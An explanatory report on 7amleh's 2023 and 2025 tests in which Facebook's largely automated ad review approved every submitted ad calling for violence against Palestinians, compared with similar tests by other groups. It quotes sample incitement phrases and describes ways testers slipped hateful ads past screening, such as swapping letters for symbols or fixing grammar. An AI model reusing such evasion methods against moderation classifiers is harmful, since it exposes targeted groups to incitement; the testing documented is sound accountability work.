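# 7amleh's 2023 test of Meta's automated ad review with ads inciting violence against Palestinians

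## How Meta screens ads, and why 7amleh decided to test it

7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, is a non-profit that campaigns for Palestinians' digital rights. In November 2023, some weeks into the war in Gaza, it submitted a set of ads in Hebrew and Arabic to Facebook to test ad review, the check that Facebook's owner, Meta, makes before a paid ad runs. The ads' text called for violence against Palestinians and plainly broke Meta's rules. Meta approved all of them, and 7amleh says it withdrew them before they could appear.

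7amleh is Arabic for "campaign", with the numeral 7 standing for an Arabic letter. The group was founded in 2013 and works in Jerusalem, Gaza, the West Bank and Israel, according to GlobalGiving's *7amleh- Arab Center for Social Media Advancement*. Its co-founder and executive director, Nadim Nashif, is a community organiser who earlier founded an association for Arab youth, according to his biography at Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network. He monitors social networks from an office in Haifa.

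Much of 7amleh's earlier work concerned posts that platforms took down without good reason. During the violence of May 2021, it put up a form for reporting such cases and received five hundred submissions in about two weeks, Columbia Journalism Review reported in a profile of Nashif. The group also formally partners with Meta on censorship and free expression, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Approved an Israeli Ad Calling for Assassination of Pro-Palestine Activist*, the main press account of the test.

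### From submission to approval

Advertisers on Facebook must follow two sets of rules. The Community Standards, which apply to everything on the platform, forbid calls for violence and statements that dehumanise people because of their race, ethnicity, religion or nationality. The Advertising Standards add limits for paid content.

Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes how the company reviews ads. When an advertiser submits an ad, its status changes to "In review" and the check starts automatically. Meta relies mainly on software for this, but its staff review some ads by hand. The check can cover the ad's images, video and text, its target audience and the web page it links to. It usually ends within 24 hours.

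If the check finds a violation, Meta rejects the ad and may also restrict the advertiser's account. The advertiser can then edit the ad, which Meta reviews as a new one, or ask Meta to reconsider the decision. If the check finds no violation, the ad can run. Meta may still review it again at any time, including after it goes live, and users who see it can report it.

Meta concedes in the same document that its review "may not detect all policy violations". According to LeadEnforce, a company that sells ad-targeting tools, Meta also says that an ad may start to appear before it has been checked against every policy. This is a vendor's paraphrase and deserves some caution, but if it is right, an approved ad may not have been checked for incitement at all.

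The procedure was much the same at the time of the test. Social Media Today quoted an earlier overview in which Facebook described a system "designed to review all ads before they go live", which relied mainly on automated technology to handle millions of ads. This review gives Meta a chance to stop an ad before any user sees it, whereas an ordinary post is usually public by the time anyone at Meta can object to it.

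Meta has since begun replacing the ad review system that 7amleh tested in 2023. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published in March, announced a phased move to more advanced AI systems for enforcing the Community Standards. The new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. Meta said it would switch only where the new systems had consistently outperformed the old ones in its tests. The announcement does not mention ad review, but MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that Meta was speeding up a shift to AI in reviewing both content and ads. It said that by the end of the year, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would handle more of the review requests that had gone to people. In October, MediaPost's *Meta* (2026) described a new language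 model for catching ads that look harmless but covertly lead people to illegal material.

### Scores and thresholds

Automated moderation depends heavily on classifiers, which are machine-learning programs that score how likely a text is to break a given rule. Developers train a classifier on many examples that people have already judged, and it then scores new texts. Meta's "hostile speech classifiers" each cover hate speech and calls to violence in a particular language.

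Someone has to decide what action a score triggers. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the general process for posts. The company's systems may remove a post when they rate a violation as nearly certain, and they send it to human reviewers when the rating is less certain. The score above which a system acts is its confidence threshold.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 comments arrive in an hour and 50 of them break the rule against incitement. With the threshold at 80%, the system removes 27 of the violations and 3 innocent comments, leaving 23 violations up. If the company lowers the threshold to 25%, the system removes 46 of the violations, but also 94 innocent comments. Leaving up content the rules forbid is called under-enforcement, and removing content they allow is called over-enforcement. With a given classifier, a company can generally reduce one only by accepting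 more of the other, so reducing both takes a better classifier.

Meta made a change of this kind in October 2023. According to *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023), after a rise in hateful Instagram comments the company lowered the certainty it required to remove a comment, from 80% to 40% in Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the occupied Palestinian territory, and then to 25% in the Palestinian territory alone. Mona Shtaya, a digital rights campaigner, argues that this stifled much legitimate Palestinian expression.

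Thresholds matter most for doubtful cases. A text that calls outright for killing civilians should score near the top of the scale, so a competent classifier would catch it with a threshold of either 80% or 25%. If such a text gets through, it is more likely that the classifier works poorly in that language or that nobody has connected it to the channel in question.

### A classifier for Arabic and none for Hebrew

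For some time Meta had no such classifier for Hebrew. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, reported this in September 2022 in a review commissioned by Meta. Meta commissioned the review after the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed moderation decisions at Meta, called for an independent examination of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. BSR examined Meta's conduct in May 2021, when a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into rocket fire from Gaza and Israeli airstrikes. Journalists generally call the review an audit, although BSR asks readers in a disclaimer not to consider it one.

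BSR found that Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew. Meta's systems proactively detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic, which BSR attributed largely to that gap and to Meta's rules on designated terrorist organisations. Meta both over-enforced and under-enforced its rules in each language. Over-enforcement was higher per user for Arabic content, while under-enforcement was higher for Hebrew content, largely because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contract moderators in the weeks before the crisis. BSR found no sign that anyone at Meta intended to favour one side, but it did identify unintentional bias, in that policies neutral on their face affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

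The evidence for these findings is uneven. BSR had data on Arabic removals, but Meta kept no metrics on under-enforcement, so the finding about Hebrew comes from internal materials and interviews. Nobody knew how often Hebrew and Arabic posts broke the rules either, so there is no baseline for judging how much Meta should have removed in each language. Meta clearly lacked the classifier, since in its reply it treated this as a gap to fill.

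Meta's Arabic classifiers had drawbacks as well as benefits for Arabic speakers. BSR thought they were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because reviewers who did not know the dialect had labelled some of the training data. Lowering a classifier's threshold wrongly flags more innocent posts when its scores are unreliable.

The eleventh of BSR's 21 recommendations was that Meta continue its work on functioning Hebrew classifiers. In its formal reply, Meta (2022) announced that it had launched one and noted that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because training needs large amounts of text. Miranda Sissons (2022), Meta's director of human rights, wrote in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact* that the company expected the classifier to "significantly improve" its handling of sudden surges in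 violating content. Meta (2023) marked the recommendation "Complete" in its September 2023 progress update.

On 27 September 2023, 7amleh (2023) welcomed the Hebrew classifier but called it essential that Meta publish data on how accurately it detected hate speech. The group also objected that Meta was closing several recommendations too early by declaring that it would give no further updates on them. This objection seems fair, because "complete" meant that Meta had kept its commitment to launch a classifier, and outsiders could not learn from it how many violations the classifier missed. Meta's final update (2025) counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented and contains no accuracy figures for Hebrew.

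Ten days after 7amleh's request, Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began. Within weeks, 7amleh had received more than 1,400 complaints about unjustified moderation, compared with 1,100 in all of 2022. Meanwhile, the Hebrew classifier was reportedly not in full use. Nashif told Columbia Journalism Review that autumn that Meta was "doing something," but that "it's not very effective."

### The ad about Paul Larudee

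Nashif turned his attention to advertising after seeing a paid ad in his own Facebook feed in October 2023, The Intercept reported. The ad called for the assassination of Paul Larudee, an American activist and co-founder of the Free Gaza Movement. In Facebook's automatic translation, it described Larudee as an antisemitic terrorist and said it was time to kill him. The advertiser was Ad Kan, a right-wing Israeli group founded by former army and intelligence officers to work against organisations it considers anti-Israeli.

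Nashif reported the ad, and Facebook took it down.

The quick removal after the report suggests that Meta's rules already covered a call to murder a named man. But the same text had earlier passed ad review. The Intercept thought the automated process had probably approved it, which fits Meta's description of how it screens most ads. There is no public record of what happened to this ad, and Meta gave no explanation that would settle whether the software found the text acceptable or a human reviewer approved it by mistake.

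Nashif suspected that the problem went beyond a single mistake, and he worried that similar ads might contribute to violence against Palestinians during the war. Ads are well suited to that because advertisers pay for reach and can choose their audience.

The other was Facebook's history in Myanmar. United Nations investigators found in 2018 that inflammatory Facebook posts had played a "determining role" in the genocide of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority there. Nashif told The Intercept that this example had taught 7amleh that Meta had a record of doing too little for marginalised communities and that its ad management system was "particularly vulnerable". The UN finding, as The Intercept relates it, supports only the first point, because it concerned posts in general. The point about ads has closer support from a 2022 experiment in which another group submitted test ads inciting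 violence against the Rohingya and Facebook approved them all.

7amleh's *Meta Should Stop Profiting from Hate* (2023) gives a slightly different account of the group's motives. It attributes the investigation to two discoveries: ads calling for the assassination of individuals, and ads calling for the expulsion of Palestinians from the West Bank to Jordan. The Intercept dates the discovery of an expulsion ad to some days after Facebook approved the test ads. If that date is right, the expulsion ad cannot have prompted the test, though it may well have affected how 7amleh presented it. Both accounts give the assassination ad as a reason for the test.

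One approved ad among millions could have been a fluke, so 7amleh submitted a batch of new ads to see how many would be approved. The ads broke the rules so openly that no reasonable reviewer could call them borderline. Hebrew was the obvious language to start with, because Meta had just announced that it had finished work on a Hebrew classifier. 7amleh assumed from Meta's update that the classifier was running on all of the company's platforms, but The Intercept could not establish whether Meta used it to screen ads.

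## The November 2023 test and Meta's response

7amleh wrote the test ads itself. Almost all public information about them comes from an article The Intercept published on 21 November 2023 and a statement 7amleh released the same week.

Some of the ads urged readers to "wipe out Gaza, its women, children and elderly", to burn the whole territory, or to bring about a holocaust of Palestinians. Others called for deporting people to other countries or for a second Nakba, the Arabic name for the flight and expulsion of Palestinians in 1948. The ads also included dehumanising language that named no act of violence, such as a description of children in Gaza as future terrorists and a phrase likening Arabs to animals.

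7amleh deliberately made the wording blatant so that Meta could not defend an approval as a judgement call. This also made the test easy to pass, so if Facebook had rejected every ad, 7amleh would have learnt little about how the system handles coded or ironic hate speech. But an approval is good evidence that subtler texts would also get through.

Some of the ads were probably easier for software to detect than others. A call to kill women and children is recognisable without background knowledge, but recognising a call for another Nakba as a threat requires information about what the Nakba was.

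7amleh says it scheduled the ads for a later date and stopped them before they ran. This let the group see Meta's decision without showing anyone the ads. It was a sensible precaution, because publishing calls to murder Gazans in the second month of a war could have caused the harm that worried Nashif.

Facebook approved every ad. According to 7amleh, this took less than an hour, which the group called alarming. The speed suggests that software made the decisions, rather than a person who could read Hebrew or Arabic. It is weak evidence that the review was poor, since a correct rejection could have come just as fast.

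The approvals are the best-documented part of the test. 7amleh gave the confirmation emails to The Intercept, and Meta, which had the most reason to deny the approvals, then confirmed them through a spokesperson.

7amleh also presented the test as proof that Meta makes money from hate. The test ads can't prove this, because advertisers generally pay when users see or click their ads, and nobody saw these. Evidence for the claim has to come from ads that ran, such as the one calling for Paul Larudee's assassination.

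### Where the accounts differ

7amleh described the test again in September 2025, in *Meta’s Role in Amplifying Harmful Content During Genocide in Gaza*. There are now three versions of the account, and they differ slightly.

| | The Intercept, 2023 | 7amleh, 2023 | 7amleh, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads submitted | 19, "in both Hebrew and Arabic" | 19 in Hebrew, and the same ads in Arabic | 19, in both languages |
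| Ads Meta later rejected | The Hebrew ones only | "The ads" | "The ads" |
| When 7amleh found the "Migrate Now" ads | Days after the approvals | Apparently before the test | Before the test |
| The Intercept's part | Received the material | Received it after the approvals | Coordinated with 7amleh on the test |

The first difference may only be one of wording. 7amleh probably wrote 19 texts and submitted each in both languages, making 38 submissions, which "19 ads, in both Hebrew and Arabic" describes loosely but fairly. The Intercept also refers to the "Arabic versions" of the ads, which fits 19 translated texts better than 19 ads divided between two languages. But none of the three accounts gives a total of 38. The uncertainty matters most for Arabic, where Facebook approved either 19 ads or a smaller number that nobody has stated.

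The accounts of the rejections are harder to reconcile. The Intercept reports that Meta retroactively rejected the Hebrew ads after The Intercept asked about them, and that the Arabic versions remained approved. 7amleh mentions notices that the ads had been rejected and makes no exception for the Arabic ones. The Intercept's account is more specific, so it deserves more weight, at least for the ads' status when its article was published.

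Meta may have rejected the Arabic ads shortly afterwards. 7amleh's web page has two dates, 21 and 22 November, and a reprint of 7amleh (2023) by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, is dated 22 November. That leaves perhaps a day for a second round of rejections. Alternatively, 7amleh may have meant only the Hebrew ads, since its statement is mostly about Hebrew.

If the Arabic ads did stay approved, someone at Meta must have rejected only the ads in front of them without dealing with the Arabic versions. Whether that was careless depends on whether the journalists showed Meta both sets, which The Intercept does not specify.

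No account dates the test submissions, so it is unclear whether the test came before or after "Migrate Now", an Arabic ad campaign aimed at Palestinians in the West Bank. 7amleh cites a Sky News Arabia story of 20 November 2023 about Facebook closing the campaign's page, so the campaign was public by then.

7amleh may have submitted the Hebrew ads first, come across "Migrate Now" a few days later, and then tried the same texts in Arabic. This sequence is a guess, but it would reconcile much of the record. 7amleh's statement introduces the Arabic ads separately and connects them with Facebook's acceptance of campaigns that target Palestinians in their own language. However, the sequence fits poorly with the group's claim that expulsion ads prompted the whole investigation, unless 7amleh had seen other such ads earlier.

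The Intercept is an independent check on the test's results only if it did not help produce them. In 2025, 7amleh wrote that it had run the experiment "in coordination with the Intercept". According to both texts from 2023, however, the group gave the outlet its material after it had received the approvals. Those texts are more detailed and were written closer to the events, and the 2025 phrase may just be a loose summary.

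The emails and rejection notices would probably settle most of these points, but the published accounts do not give their dates or number. Outsiders also cannot reconstruct the test from Meta's public Ad Library, which lists ads only once they have started to run. These gaps do not affect the main result, because Facebook approved every ad at the first review in all three versions.

### "Both machines and people make mistakes"

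Erin McPike, a Facebook spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company had approved the ads by accident. She said that despite its investments, the company would sometimes miss things or take them down in error, because "both machines and people make mistakes". She said this was why "ads can be reviewed multiple times, including once they go live".

McPike called the approvals accidental, and so accepted that the ads should have been rejected. Meta did not argue that their text was allowed or that 7amleh had misread the rules.

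The remark about mistakes is true of any system that checks millions of ads, but it explains one bad approval better than a whole batch. Accidental errors should be scattered, and Facebook approved every ad in both languages, which looks more like a gap in the system than bad luck. McPike also did not say whether machines or people made these mistakes.

7amleh complained in its statement that Meta has a record of apologising for individual problems without making systemic changes. McPike's reply, as The Intercept quotes it, does little to answer that complaint, because he announced no change to ad review and no inquiry into why the ads had passed.

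Her point about later review is a better defence, because the test cannot refute it. 7amleh withdrew the ads before they ran, so no user could report them and Meta had no live ad to check again. The test therefore does not show whether Facebook would have taken the ads down within minutes or left them up for weeks. The retroactive rejections do not show this either, since they came only after a journalist had contacted the company.

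The Larudee ad, which called for killing a named man, is more informative on this point because it ran. A later check worked, but only after Nashif had reported the ad. The Intercept does not report how long the ad had been up or how many people had seen it. "Migrate Now" also ran before Facebook closed its page, though 7amleh does not explain what led to the closure.

User reports are a particularly unreliable safeguard in advertising, because advertisers can choose their audience and people who sympathise with an ad are unlikely to report it. The Larudee ad happened to reach the director of a Palestinian digital rights group. If only people who agreed with it had seen it, its removal might have depended on Meta's software catching it in a later review, and the same software may have approved it in the first place.

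Meta could test McPike's claim by checking its own records for how many ads it rejects after they go live, how long those ads had been running, and how often a user's report led to the rejection. The Intercept quotes no such figures from her.

### Was the Hebrew classifier at fault?

The Intercept also asked McPike whether the approvals reflected an underlying problem with the hostile speech classifier. She did not answer.

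The outlet saw two possible explanations, that the Hebrew classifier worked badly or that Meta was not using it to screen ads. A poor classifier would need better training data, whereas Meta would only need to connect a good one to ad review. 7amleh described the experiment as a test of Meta's Hebrew classifiers, but that is correct only if ad review uses them.

The Intercept found the approval of the Arabic ads especially surprising because Meta's Arabic classifier was older than its Hebrew one and the company had just lowered its threshold for some content. A fault in the Hebrew classifier alone would explain only the Hebrew approvals, but if ad review did not use such classifiers at all, that would explain the approvals in both languages.

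This makes the second explanation somewhat more likely but doesn't prove it. The lower threshold applied to comments on Instagram, and Meta may have used a different one for ads, or none. The Arabic classifier may also have been bad at detecting this kind of incitement, since Arabic texts demanding the death of Palestinians are presumably rare in its training data.

If the classifier was screening ads, it had missed blatant incitement two months after Meta marked the work on it "Complete". If it was not, Meta had left paid content without a safeguard that it was presenting to critics as an achievement.

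### Coverage in the press

Other outlets repeated the story within days without adding evidence, and some garbled it. The Indian news agency IANS condensed The Intercept's article into a short item, which appeared as Telangana Today's *Facebook greenlit ads urging violence on Palestinians* (2023) and National Herald's *Facebook approved ads calling for violence against Palestinians*. Neither version mentions that the ads were a test or that 7amleh had written them. Both report that the ads were removed from the platform, although they had never run there. The next sentence in Telangana Today attributes "the ad" to Ad Kan, the group behind the Larudee ad, so a reader could easily mistake all the ads for a real Israeli campaign.

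Digital Rights Monitor's *Meta approved ads calling for violence against Palestinians* (2023) made clear that 7amleh was testing Meta, but it seems to have counted the real ads about expulsion to Jordan among the test ads. A roundup by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre mentions only ads in Hebrew. 7amleh did not clear up the discrepancies either. Its *Digital Rights Weekly Update 17* (2023) lists the group's statement and The Intercept's article together without commenting on where they disagree.

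## The 2025 repeat, similar tests, and what test ads can show

7amleh repeated the experiment on 26 May 2025, eighteen months after the first, to see whether Meta had improved ad review. It submitted 40 ads, all in Hebrew this time, and aimed 20 at users in the occupied West Bank and 20 at users in Israel. Meta approved all of them. As before, 7amleh never meant the ads to run.

According to 7amleh, every ad contained direct incitement or called for the erasure of Gaza or the Palestinians. The group published the text of three ads. One advises Gazans to leave for Egypt because "we will burn Gaza", another calls for burning Gaza with all its inhabitants, and the third calls for a second Nakba.

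7amleh does not make clear whether it wrote 40 different texts, wrote 20 and submitted each to both audiences, or reused an even smaller number. It also does not explain why it chose the West Bank as an audience for Hebrew ads, which both Israeli settlers and some Palestinians there could read. Meta approved all the ads for both audiences, so the test showed no difference between them.

The 2025 repeat is less well documented than the original test. Meta confirmed the 2023 approvals when a journalist asked about them, but 7amleh's 2025 report contains no reply from the company, which does not seem to have answered in public. The result is still credible because it matches one that Meta has already admitted. It also makes Meta's earlier explanation less convincing. By May 2025 the company had had a year and a half to fix the problem, and some bad publicity to prompt it, so a lapse was harder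 to excuse than in the first weeks of a war, when the classifier was new.

### Meta's changes of January 2025

Between the two tests, Meta loosened its moderation. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace its fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to each other's posts. Meta also cut back enforcement against violations it considered less serious. Fortune (2025) reported that it had also relaxed its hate speech rules on immigration status, sexual orientation and gender identity. Amnesty International (2026) argues in a briefing on Hungary that Meta's policy decisions, including weaker safeguards for high-risk groups and much less proactive moderation, have harmed LGBTI people there.

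The effect of the January changes on ads is only partly clear. Meta told advertisers that Community Notes would cover ordinary posts and not paid ads, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by MediaPost. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Business Standard's *'Community Notes' model on Meta platforms will not apply to paid ads* (2025) dismissed claims that went beyond the company's official statements as "pure speculation". The marketing agency Merge read all the changes as applying only to unpaid posts. But advertisers must also follow the Community Standards, so a looser hate speech rule in those standards could allow more in ads too. It is not publicly known whether Meta also reduced its automatic screening of ads.

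These changes probably do not explain the result of the repeat. Meta had approved all of 7amleh's ads in 2023, before Zuckerberg's announcement, and a call to burn a population alive is a serious violation. In February 2025, with the new rules in place, Meta also said that similarly violent ads in Germany broke its policies.

### Tests by other groups

The German ads came from one of several tests that other groups have run on Facebook in the same way. Global Witness, a London-based campaign group, ran most of the early ones with various partners and describes them in its *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023). It ran another in Ireland, which The Irish Times covered in *Hateful ads submitted to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube approved by platforms* (2023). Ekō, a consumer campaign group, ran the tests in India and Germany. Inc42's *Meta Approved Inflammatory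 Ads In India Spreading Disinformation, Inciting Violence* gives the Indian figures, and Swindle (2025) reported the German ones in *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election*.

| Test | Content of the ads | Approved by Meta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, 2022 | Incitement against the Rohingya, in Burmese | 8 of 8 | Global Witness |
| Ethiopia, 2022 | Incitement against three ethnic groups, in Amharic | 12 of 12, then 2 of 2 | Global Witness |
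| Kenya, 2022 | Ethnic hatred and calls to violence, in Swahili and English | 20 of 20, half of them after edits | Global Witness |
| United States, 2022 | Death threats against election workers, in English and Spanish | 15 of 20 | Global Witness |
| Norway, by March 2023 | Hate speech and disinformation, mostly in Norwegian | 12 of 12 | Global Witness |
| Ireland, 2023 | Violent hatred of LGBTQ+ people | 8 of 10 | The Irish Times |
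| India, 2024 | Anti-Muslim incitement and disinformation, in five languages | 14 of 22 | Inc42 |
| Germany, 2025 | Incitement against Muslims and Jews, in German | 5 of 10 | Swindle |

The Ethiopian test is especially damaging to Meta. The twelve texts in Global Witness' *‘Now is the time to kill’* came from real Facebook posts that people had already reported to the company. Seven of those posts were no longer on the platform, and even a simple system that compared new ads with removed posts might have stopped those seven. When Global Witness told Meta about the approvals, the company conceded that the ads should not have passed. A week later the group submitted two more examples, and Facebook approved both within hours.

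In Kenya, Facebook at first rejected the English ads for bad grammar and profanity. Global Witness corrected the grammar and removed the swear words, and Facebook then accepted the ads with the hate speech still in them. Some part of ad review evidently checked the ads' language, but it did not stop the calls to violence.

Poor coverage of less widely spoken languages cannot be the whole explanation either. For the American test, Global Witness and researchers at New York University collected ten real death threats against election workers and submitted each in both English and Spanish. According to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, Facebook approved nine of the English versions and six of the Spanish ones. Damon McCoy, one of the researchers, said in a press report archived by the AI Incident Database that he had expected "a really simple keyword search" to flag such ads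 for a person to check. YouTube and TikTok suspended the testers' accounts, so catching these threats was technically possible.

In Germany, Meta rejected five of the ten ads, but Ekō said it did so because they might count as political advertising, which has extra requirements. It rejected none for hate speech or incitement, and the ads it approved included calls to gas Muslim immigrants and to burn synagogues. X approved all ten ads. In India, according to Ekō's *Meta AI ads investigation* (2024), Meta rejected five ads under its rules on hate speech and violence and three more as possible political ads. Its ad review can therefore sometimes detect hate speech.

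Facebook has also done better in some tests of election disinformation. Ortutay (2024), in *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation*, reported that Facebook approved only one of eight ads in a Global Witness test in October 2024, before the US presidential election. Some of the ads encouraged violence, and the testers had replaced letters with numbers and symbols, which should have made the wording harder to detect. Global Witness said Facebook's moderation had improved since its test two years earlier. The result is good evidence of progress in the United States, but it doesn't show whether Facebook has improved its moderation of ads in Hebrew.

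The most recent test comes from Brazil. For Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026), published in August, researchers submitted 14 ads containing election disinformation and one neutral ad about the election. Facebook approved eight of the false ads. It held back the other six and the neutral ad only because the account had not completed the identity check required for political ads. Without the neutral ad, a reader might have thought Facebook had detected the disinformation in those six. Amnesty wrote to Meta in July and had received no response by publication.

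### How Meta has answered

Meta told The Intercept in 2023 that machines and people both make mistakes. It had told Global Witness the same thing about Ethiopia in 2022, in almost the same words, and used much of that reply again for Kenya. Its replies on Norway and Ireland also match each other closely. In both, a spokesperson said that such ads should not be approved but had never gone live. The Irish Examiner's *Hateful ‘burn all gays’ ads approved for publication* has the Irish reply. A company may reasonably reuse a statement, but a reused one is unlikely to reflect an inquiry into why a particular batch of ads passed.

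Meta was more specific about Myanmar. It did not answer Global Witness, but it told the Associated Press that it had built a team of Burmese speakers and invested in technology for the language. Meta approved all eight test ads, which suggests that these measures were not working well for ads.

In the German case, Meta said its systems had detected and disabled the advertiser's page before the company knew of the research. This is Meta's best answer in any of these cases because it cites action its systems took without prompting from a journalist or campaigner, but Meta did not say what triggered that action. 7amleh does not mention Meta taking any similar action against its account in either test.

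Meta objected that the test with American death threats used a small sample of ads and did not represent what people see on its platforms. Global Witness replied that its tests together came to more than 100 ads, and that outsiders cannot submit many more without a large number of accounts, which Meta forbids. A small sample is a poor basis for estimating how often something happens, but can be enough to show that a safeguard fails on cases it ought to catch easily.

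### What 40 approvals out of 40 can prove

The sample size matters less than Meta's objection implies. Suppose that ad review approves each ad like 7amleh's with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all 19 ads in a test pass is then *p*¹⁹. If review caught half of such ads, all 19 would pass about once in 524,000 tests.

The lower limit for *p* is the value at which there would be only a 5% chance of every ad being approved. For 19 ads, that is the nineteenth root of 0.05, or about 0.85. So 19 approvals out of 19 would imply, with 95% confidence, that Meta approves at least about 85% of such ads. With 40 approvals out of 40, the limit would rise to about 93%. The eight Rohingya ads give a limit of only about 69%.

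These figures are too precise, because the decisions were probably not independent. As far as is known, 7amleh submitted each batch around the same time, the ads had similar wording, and the same software presumably checked them. If the 2025 test consisted of 20 texts submitted twice, and the second decision always repeated the first, there were only 20 observations and the limit drops to 86%. If a single fault let everything through, such as a classifier that nobody had connected to ad review, all 40 approvals count as one observation and the limit drops to 5%, which leaves the approval rate almost unknown.

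This does not help Meta much, because the same doubt that weakens the percentage also weakens the claim that the approvals were accidents.

The result can also depend on who submits an ad and when. Global Witness submitted the same 20 ads with false claims about the 2022 US midterm elections twice, two days apart. The first time it used an account outside the United States, and Facebook approved three of the ten English ads and two of the ten Spanish ones. The second time it used a different account inside the United States, and Facebook approved two of the English ads and five of the Spanish ones. The difference must have come from the account, the location, the date or inconsistency in the review. 7amleh does not report trying its ads from several accounts, so its percentages may hold only for one advertiser on one day.

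Even with perfect independence, 93% would be the approval rate only for ads like those 7amleh wrote. Nobody knows how closely the test ads resemble what real advertisers submit, so the figure can't be taken as the share of all hateful ads that get through. Groups may also be less likely to publicise a test that Facebook passes, which would make the published results look worse than the full record. The 2024 American test is an exception, but its headline finding was TikTok's failure.

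### What the tests leave out

7amleh's tests lacked several useful comparisons, most importantly a matched set of ads in which only the target changes, such as the same call to burn a city aimed at Israelis. Without one, the tests cannot show that Meta protects Palestinians less than other people. The Ethiopian test came closer to this design, with equal numbers of ads against Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayans, but Facebook approved all of them, so no difference could appear. Ekō's German ads attacked both Muslims and Jews, and Meta approved ads against each group.

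7amleh also did not submit the same texts in English. Meta might not have caught those either, since in the American test the English threats got through more often than the Spanish ones. Testers can include this comparison from the start, as Global Witness and a public interest law firm did in South Africa when they submitted ten ads abusing women journalists in each of four languages, including English.

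Harmless ads would have helped test whether Meta enforced its rules unequally. If Meta had rejected an innocent Arabic ad about Gaza while approving a Hebrew ad that called for burning Gaza, that would have been much stronger evidence of unequal enforcement than Meta approving another violent ad. An ordinary Hebrew ad would have added less, since Meta would probably have approved it too.

The unpublished texts are a smaller problem. 7amleh has good reason not to print dozens of calls for murder, but it could let other researchers check them. Global Witness gave the wording of its ads to Meta's Oversight Board, and Cybersecurity for Democracy offers its texts to researchers on request. Access to 7amleh's full set would show whether it used 40 different texts and whether all were as blatant as the published examples.

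Test ads cannot show what happened inside Meta, whichever ads are chosen. An advertiser receives a decision and sometimes a reason, but not the classifier's name or score, so the repeat could not show whether the Hebrew classifier had failed or had never screened the ads. An ad's format can also affect the result. The ads in the Ethiopia test were pictures of text, so software would have had to extract the words before a text classifier could process them.

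Tests with withdrawn ads also cannot measure how many bad ads Meta catches later, because that requires ads that ran. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) documents more than 300 that appeared on Facebook and Instagram this year. According to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026), they reached more than 29,000 people. Meta had removed about half by 1 September and took down the rest after learning of them from outsiders. The material is very different from 7amleh's, so the proportion may not be the same for incitement in Hebrew.

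7amleh's central finding holds despite doubts about sample size and independence. Twice, eighteen months apart, Meta's ad review approved every ad in a batch that called for atrocities against Palestinians. Some of the group's wider claims go beyond what its tests support. It concluded in 2025 that Meta's ad moderation "appears unchanged", but a system can change a lot and still miss the same ads. It also wrote that Meta approves such content "particularly in Hebrew". The ad tests do not support this, because Facebook also approved the Arabic ads in 2023 and 7amleh submitted no Arabic ads in 2025.

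## Nashif's conclusions and the evidence from inside Meta

Nashif and 7amleh concluded from the 2023 test that Meta's Hebrew classifier does not work well, that the company is biased against Palestinians, that it profits from incitement, and that it may share the blame for violence on the ground. The test ads alone cannot settle any of these claims. Leaked documents, counts of removed posts and ads that actually ran provide further evidence, which supports the claim about the classifier much better than the claim about violence.

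### The Hebrew classifier

"We know that Meta's Hebrew classifiers are not operating effectively," Nashif told The Intercept after the test. He had already told the outlet in October 2023, for *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis*, that the classifier seemed "very ineffective", citing hundreds of reports 7amleh had received of Hebrew incitement that broke Meta's rules and was still online.

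Better evidence came from Meta itself that month. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* reported, in a passage The Intercept quotes, that the company had acknowledged internally that it was not using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it did not have enough data for the system to work adequately. 7amleh mentioned this admission in its statement on the test, though the admission is hard to reconcile with 7amleh's assumption that the classifier was running on all of Meta's platforms.

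The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) added evidence about how Meta checks its own moderation. A former employee gave the newspaper internal guidelines, current as of spring 2024, that describe a measure called "policy precision". Human experts review decisions by moderators and automated systems and score how accurately they followed Meta's rules. Meta did this for Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai, among other languages. According to the guidelines, such scoring was "unfeasible" for part of Meta's Hebrew moderation because of an "absence of translation". The former employee said that Meta lacked reviewers who knew Hebrew and that it checked Hebrew decisions only ad hoc.

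Meta replied that it had "multiple systems in place" to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors. This is compatible with the documents, since Meta could have Hebrew speakers check some decisions without producing the regular score it has for Arabic. Without that score, Meta could have had a bad Hebrew classifier and not noticed, though the missing score doesn't prove that it did. The missing score may also explain why 7amleh never got the accuracy figures it asked for in September 2023.

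Posts that Meta removed only after a complaint are more direct evidence. Between October 2023 and May 2025, 7amleh verified 2,265 cases of harmful content on Meta's platforms, many in Hebrew, and reported them to the company, which removed most of them. In most cases, then, Meta agreed that the content should be removed, but its software had not caught it before 7amleh reported it. These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside Meta knows how much Hebrew incitement the software did catch.

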